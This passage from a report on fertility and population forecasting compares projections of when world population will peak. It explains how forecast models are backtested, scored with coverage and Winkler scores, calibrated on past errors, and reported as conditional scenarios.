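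This doesn't show that NeuralTFR is right. In the historical test, its forecasts were 0.11 too low on average for populations at or above replacement level, a group that includes a third of the 130 populations. That error is larger than NeuralTFR's distance from either published mean. NeuralTFR is a more reliable benchmark for countries with a TFR between 1.5 and 2.1, because many countries have been in that range before. Their TFR falls by an average of 0.15 by 2038 in NeuralTFR's forecasts and by only 0.05 in the UN's. BayesTFR's past forecasts in this range tended to be too high, so the UN's slower decline needs a justification. So does GBD's larger number of countries below 1.3, which would have to come from expected changes in schooling, contraception or its other covariates.

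### When world population will peak

Public debate mostly compares projections on a single result, the year in which world population peaks. In the UN's 2024 projections, population peaks at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s, then falls slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. China accounts for much of the slowdown, shrinking from 1.4 billion people to 633 million. But the UN Population Division expects 126 countries, including India and Nigeria, to keep growing at least until 2054. The 2024 edition was still its latest in September 2026.

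Others expect an earlier peak. In Vollset and colleagues' reference scenario, the population peaks at 9.7 billion in 2064, according to The Lancet's *World population likely to shrink after mid-century* (2020). The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, in *Terra Incognita* (2026), expect a lower and even earlier peak of about 9 billion around 2056, as reported by Aris in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

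Their most quoted claim is that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, two decades or more before the UN expects it. Much of this gap comes from using different replacement thresholds. They put replacement for the world as a whole at about 2.20, rather than the usual 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a world TFR of 2.24 that drops below 2.1 around 2050. If that fall is steady, it passes 2.20 in the early 2030s, so with the same threshold the two dates are only about six years apart.

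The 1.3 billion difference between the two peaks overstates the population gap, because the peaks are about thirty years apart and the UN's projected population is still growing at the earlier one, in 2056. Different starting values explain some of the remaining gap. Aris reports that 37 countries recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. If that is one year's shortfall and it continues for thirty years, it adds up to about 50 million people. Even if the worldwide shortfall were ten times as large, the total would be only half a billion.

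The rest has to come from a faster decline. According to The Week's *Have we reached peak population?*, Fernández-Villaverde has said that the world is on the UN's "low fertility" path and that this could bring a population peak of about nine billion as soon as 2054. That path is 0.5 children per woman below the UN's medium projection, whereas in 2038 NeuralTFR is only 0.05 below it and GBD 0.15. If the world stayed on the low path, fertility would therefore fall much faster than past experience suggests, and faster than in the most pessimistic of the three large projection systems.

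Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick base their view of the decline on a single-factor model that splits each country's fertility since 1950 into a component common to all countries and a country-specific trend. The common component peaked in 1978. Of the 236 country trends, 219 are negative and none is levelling off. This is good evidence that the decline is not confined to rich countries, but a trend fitted to past data can't be used to tell when the decline will end.

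They rely on judgement for that. They expect only a small rebound as women stop postponing births, with fertility staying near 1 child per woman in East Asia, at around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps holding near 1.5 in northern Europe. Ciganda and colleagues note that the UN instead projects average fertility in countries past their population peak to rise to 1.4 by 2100. Recent figures from Singapore support the lower forecasts. Raftery and colleagues projected that its TFR would level off at 1.5, but according to Aris it was 0.87 in 2025. South Korea's TFR, however, has risen for two years in a row, though only to around 0.8.

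Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also conclude that none of the usual explanations, such as income, housing costs, childcare or women's education, accounts for the worldwide pattern. A schooling or childcare scenario could still be valid, because a covariate can raise or lower fertility by a tenth of a child per woman in one country even if it explains little of the decline almost everywhere. But their conclusion means that a better forecast of schooling may do little to settle when the world population will peak.

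## Testing and reporting conditional scenarios

Projections to 2100 can't be checked yet, so forecasters test their models on past years. They withhold the latest data, forecast the missing years from the rest and measure the errors. A model with covariates can be tested in two ways. In the first, the forecaster also forecasts the covariates, such as schooling and contraceptive use, and the errors show how accurate the model would have been in practice. In the second, the forecaster uses their actual values, and the errors show how well the model predicts fertility once the covariates are known. Neither test shows what would happen if a government changed schooling, so the effect of an intervention has to be tested separately.

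### Forecasting 2015–2020 with and without covariates

Liu ran both forecast tests on 97 countries, with 2015–2020 as the missing period. For the version with forecast covariates, Liu re-estimated the covariate models using, as far as possible, only data available before 2015. The table gives the root mean squared error in births per woman.

| TFR before the forecast | Countries | Liu's model, forecast covariates | Liu's model, actual covariates | BayesTFR, no covariates |
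|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97 | 0.1234 | 0.1197 | 0.1215 |
| Below 2.1 | 18 | 0.0999 | 0.0999 | 0.0999 |
| 2.1 to 2.75 | 27 | 0.0658 | 0.0800 | 0.0697 |
| 2.75 to 4.6 | 25 | 0.1887 | 0.1832 | 0.1890 |
| 4.6 or more | 27 | 0.1039 | 0.0856 | 0.0916 |

Liu's model had a 1.5% smaller error than BayesTFR with the actual covariates and a 1.6% larger error with forecast ones. In the countries with the highest fertility, the actual covariates reduced the error by 7% and the forecast ones increased it by 13%. In countries with fertility between 2.1 and 2.75, the forecast covariates gave better results than the actual ones, probably because errors in the covariates happened to offset other errors. The three columns are identical below 2.1 because Liu's model uses BayesTFR there.

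Covariates can add this little accuracy and still be necessary for a scenario. In an ordinary five-year period they stay close to their expected paths, whereas a scenario deliberately moves them a long way off. Suppose that the baseline's typical error is 0.12, that schooling departs from its expected path with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that its coefficient is 1.90. Those departures then change the TFR by only about 0.019, and knowing them perfectly would reduce the typical error to

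√(0.12² − 0.019²) = 0.118

But a scenario with ten extra points of schooling changes the TFR by 0.19, which is more than the whole typical error.

Liu's five-year test covers only ordinary changes in schooling, because schooling has never spread as fast as in the target scenarios. The test can't show how errors build up over eighty years or whether the assumptions about low fertility are right. All 97 forecasts are also for the same five years, which may have been unusually easy or hard to predict. Liu took the outcomes from the UN's 2019 edition, which came out before the period had ended, so some of the "actual" TFRs must be partly projections. The UN makes those projections with BayesTFR, so both models may look more accurate than they are.

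### Testing the effect of an intervention

If half of the schooling coefficient reflects new ideas about family size, it is a mistake to treat the whole coefficient as causal. Forecast scores cannot reveal this mistake as long as schooling and those ideas keep spreading together, because the model makes the same forecasts under either interpretation.

To check a policy's effect, a researcher has to compare people or places that the policy treated differently, as in the Ghana scholarship trial. If a government plans to open schools in some districts several years before others, forecasters can publish beforehand the difference in births that their model implies, then compare it with the actual difference. The comparison is most convincing if a lottery decides which districts go first.

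### Coverage and the Winkler score

Prediction intervals also need to be tested for coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Coverage should be close to 95% for a 95% interval. In Liu's tests, it was 96.9% (94 of 97 countries) for each of the three sets of forecasts.

Coverage alone is a poor score, because a forecaster can always raise it by making every interval wider. The Winkler score, also called the interval score, counts width as well:

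score = width of the interval + (2 / α) × distance by which the outcome misses it

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, so for an 80% interval α is 0.2 and the penalty is ten times the distance. Lower scores are better.

For example, the medians of ten forecasts might be wrong by 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.14, 0.16, 0.20 and 0.28 births per woman. The table compares three possible 80% intervals around these medians.

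| Interval | Coverage | Width | Average penalty | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ± 0.10 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median ± 0.18 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Median ± 0.40 | 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The interval with the right coverage gets the best score because of the size of the penalty for misses. Moving both limits outwards by 0.01 adds 0.02 to every score but reduces the penalty for each miss by about 0.10. These effects cancel out when one outcome in five is a miss.

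In the fifteen-year test by Ciganda and colleagues, BayesTFR had narrower 80% intervals than NeuralTFR or the spline regression for populations that started between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, but its Winkler scores were worse. By the last five years, its intervals contained only about 63% of outcomes.

### Simple methods as a benchmark

An error of 0.12 is hard to judge without knowing how well a much simpler method would have done. In *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018) compared 20 methods, with 162 variants, for forecasting completed cohort fertility. They cut off each cohort's record at an age between 20 and 39, forecast its births up to age 40, and compared the resulting total with the actual one. Their main data covered 1,096 birth cohorts in 29 mostly rich countries.

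The simplest method, frozen rates, assumes that the birth rate at each age stays at its latest level. Only two simple extrapolations of past trends and two Bayesian models that also use data from other countries consistently did better. Half of the frozen-rate forecasts were within 1.6% of the true value, compared with 0.8% for the top-ranked method. Results for 201 countries in the UN's data were broadly similar.

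Simple extrapolation was up to 40% more accurate than frozen rates for women over 30, but usually had no advantage for women under 25. This matters for long-run scenarios, which mostly concern women who have barely started having children or are not yet born. The intervals were a bigger problem than the central forecasts, because only eight of the 20 methods provided any, and six of those greatly understated the uncertainty.

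The comparison covers the methods that existed in 2018, but NeuralTFR's close match with a spline regression fits the same pattern. In an interview with the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2018), the researchers advised anyone proposing a new method to check that it beats at least frozen rates or simple extrapolation. They also published code for the comparison.

### Correcting a Finnish forecast with past errors

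Errors in past forecasts can also show how wide an interval should be. *Time Series Based Errors and Empirical Errors in Fertility Forecasts* (Keilman and Pham, 2004) compares the errors implied by its models for four Nordic countries with the errors in official forecasts made since 1969. *Calibrating Probabilistic Forecast Paths on Past Forecast Errors* (Duerst, Schöley and colleagues) uses past errors to correct a whole set of simulated futures for Finland.

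Their model assumes that Finnish women will keep postponing births, but more and more slowly, until postponement stops in 2050. The median TFR therefore rises from 1.26 in 2023 to 1.56 in 2070. They correct this forecast in three steps:

1. They apply the model to older data from Finland, Sweden and Norway, as if forecasting from earlier dates, and record the logarithm of the actual TFR divided by the forecast.
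2. They fit a distribution to these errors. It can be lopsided, and its spread can grow with the number of years ahead.
3. They give each of 5,000 simulated paths a new value with the same rank. A path at the 90th percentile in 2050, for example, moves to the 90th percentile of the distribution based on past errors.

The model's past forecasts were mostly too high, so the correction lowers the median for 2070 to 1.44. The 95% interval, originally 1.2 to 2.0, becomes about 1.1 to 1.7. The chance that the TFR in 2070 will be below its 2023 level is 14%.

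Duerst and colleagues checked the 95% intervals against later data from the same three countries and against data from Denmark, with forecasts up to 47 years ahead.

| Forecast | Coverage | Average width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 0.77 | 2.38 |
| Frozen rates | 82% | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Corrected model | 91% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Before the correction, the model did worse than frozen rates. The corrected intervals are narrower on average but contain more outcomes, because they start wider, widen more slowly and allow for forecasts that are too high.

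The original forecast was conditional on postponement stopping by 2050, but the correction makes the interval allow for that assumption to fail. It does so because the past errors include those that arose when postponement did not follow the model's assumption. A planner who wants the most likely range of Finnish fertility needs this corrected interval. The interval around a conditional scenario should instead use the errors that remain when the forecaster knows the covariates' actual values.

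### Why tests look more certain than they are

Beyond 15 years, the correction depends on little more than one Finnish and one Swedish fertility history, because the Norwegian forecasts used for it last only 15 years. The two Finnish forecasts used for the correction start in 1974 and 1975 and run for 47 years, so they have 46 years in common. The Finnish forecast used to check the result starts in 1976 and covers almost the same years. The Swedish forecasts overlap in the same way. Denmark, which Duerst and colleagues left out of the correction, provides a more independent check, but its fertility may have responded to some of the same events.

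Ciganda and colleagues' test has a milder version of the problem. Its three fifteen-year forecasts give 45 forecast years for each population but cover only 26 calendar years, from 1996 to 2021. Errors also persist from year to year. NeuralTFR's 95% intervals contained every outcome in 57% of populations, but fewer than 80% of outcomes in another 6%. If each forecast year had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the intervals would have contained every outcome in only about 10% of populations.

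Shared regional events reduce the amount of evidence further. If n countries fall into regional groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, the average error is only as precise as it would be with

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent countries. With 97 countries in groups of about five, and the correlation of 0.25 that Liu and Raftery estimated, the result is 49. The margin of error around a model's average bias is then 1.4 times as large as a calculation with 97 independent countries would suggest.

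Forecasters can allow for correlated errors by resampling whole regions instead of single countries, and by using test periods that don't overlap where the data cover enough years. Ciganda and colleagues consider a difference's statistical significance, its size, and whether it has the same sign for all three starting dates.

### Paired draws for the scenario difference

A planner who wants to know what a policy would change needs an interval for the difference in TFR between scenarios, not just for the TFR in each. The forecaster can get one from the paired runs suggested earlier for Nigeria. The two runs in a pair share the baseline curve, coefficients, random errors and GDP path, and differ only in schooling and contraceptive use. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of thousands of paired differences give a 95% interval. For an interval on the difference in population, the two runs should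 also share death and migration rates.

In Liu's model, the random error cancels completely in the first five-year step, leaving only uncertainty about the coefficients and the covariate paths. In later steps it cancels only partly, because the expected fall in TFR depends on the level each run has reached.

The intervals for Nigeria show how much pairing could matter. In 2030–2035 they imply standard deviations of about 0.51 for the TFR in the reference scenario and 0.53 with both goals met and no unmet need. If the correlation between the paired results is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

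√(0.51² + 0.53² − 2 × ρ × 0.51 × 0.53)

If the draws are unrelated, ρ is zero, and the 95% interval around the difference of 0.50 runs from about −0.9 to 1.9. If pairing raised ρ to 0.95, a made-up but plausible value, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. The unrelated draws would wrongly suggest that the policy could easily raise fertility by half a child.

Each of Liu's contraception scenario paths is a modified reference path, so the two are easy to pair. The schooling target paths come from a separate set of simulations, so a forecaster would have to match them to the reference paths by rank, pairing the fastest target path with the fastest reference path.

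### What a scenario report should include

The table lists the minimum information a reader needs to judge a scenario, using universal lower secondary schooling in Nigeria by 2030 as the example.

| Item | For the Nigerian schooling scenario |
|---|---|
| The covariate path and its likelihood | Women's schooling in each five-year period, and the share of reference simulations in which it spreads as fast |
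| The reference path | The expected spread of schooling without a new policy, and the date of the data behind it |
| The source of each effect size | National histories from 114 countries with a TFR above 2.5, with a smaller and very uncertain effect in sub-Saharan Africa |
| The causal assumptions | After adjustment for the expected fall in fertility and for economic growth, nothing else changes both schooling and births |
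| Intervals for levels and for the difference | A TFR of 3.26 to 5.24 in 2030–2035 without the policy and 3.16 to 5.02 with it, plus an interval from paired draws for the difference of 0.18 |
| Results with at least one other baseline | The same schooling effect added to frozen rates or to a spline regression |

If none of several thousand reference simulations comes near the scenario's path, the report should state this plainly, because readers may mistake the scenario for a forecast.

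Running the scenarios with a second baseline is worth the extra work because the choice of baseline can change both the projected level of fertility, as in the UK pandemic scenarios, and the difference between scenarios. With frozen rates, a gap of 0.10 in the TFR is still 0.10 five years later, but with BayesTFR's double logistic curve it can grow or shrink. When two reasonable baselines give clearly different results, the report should include both.
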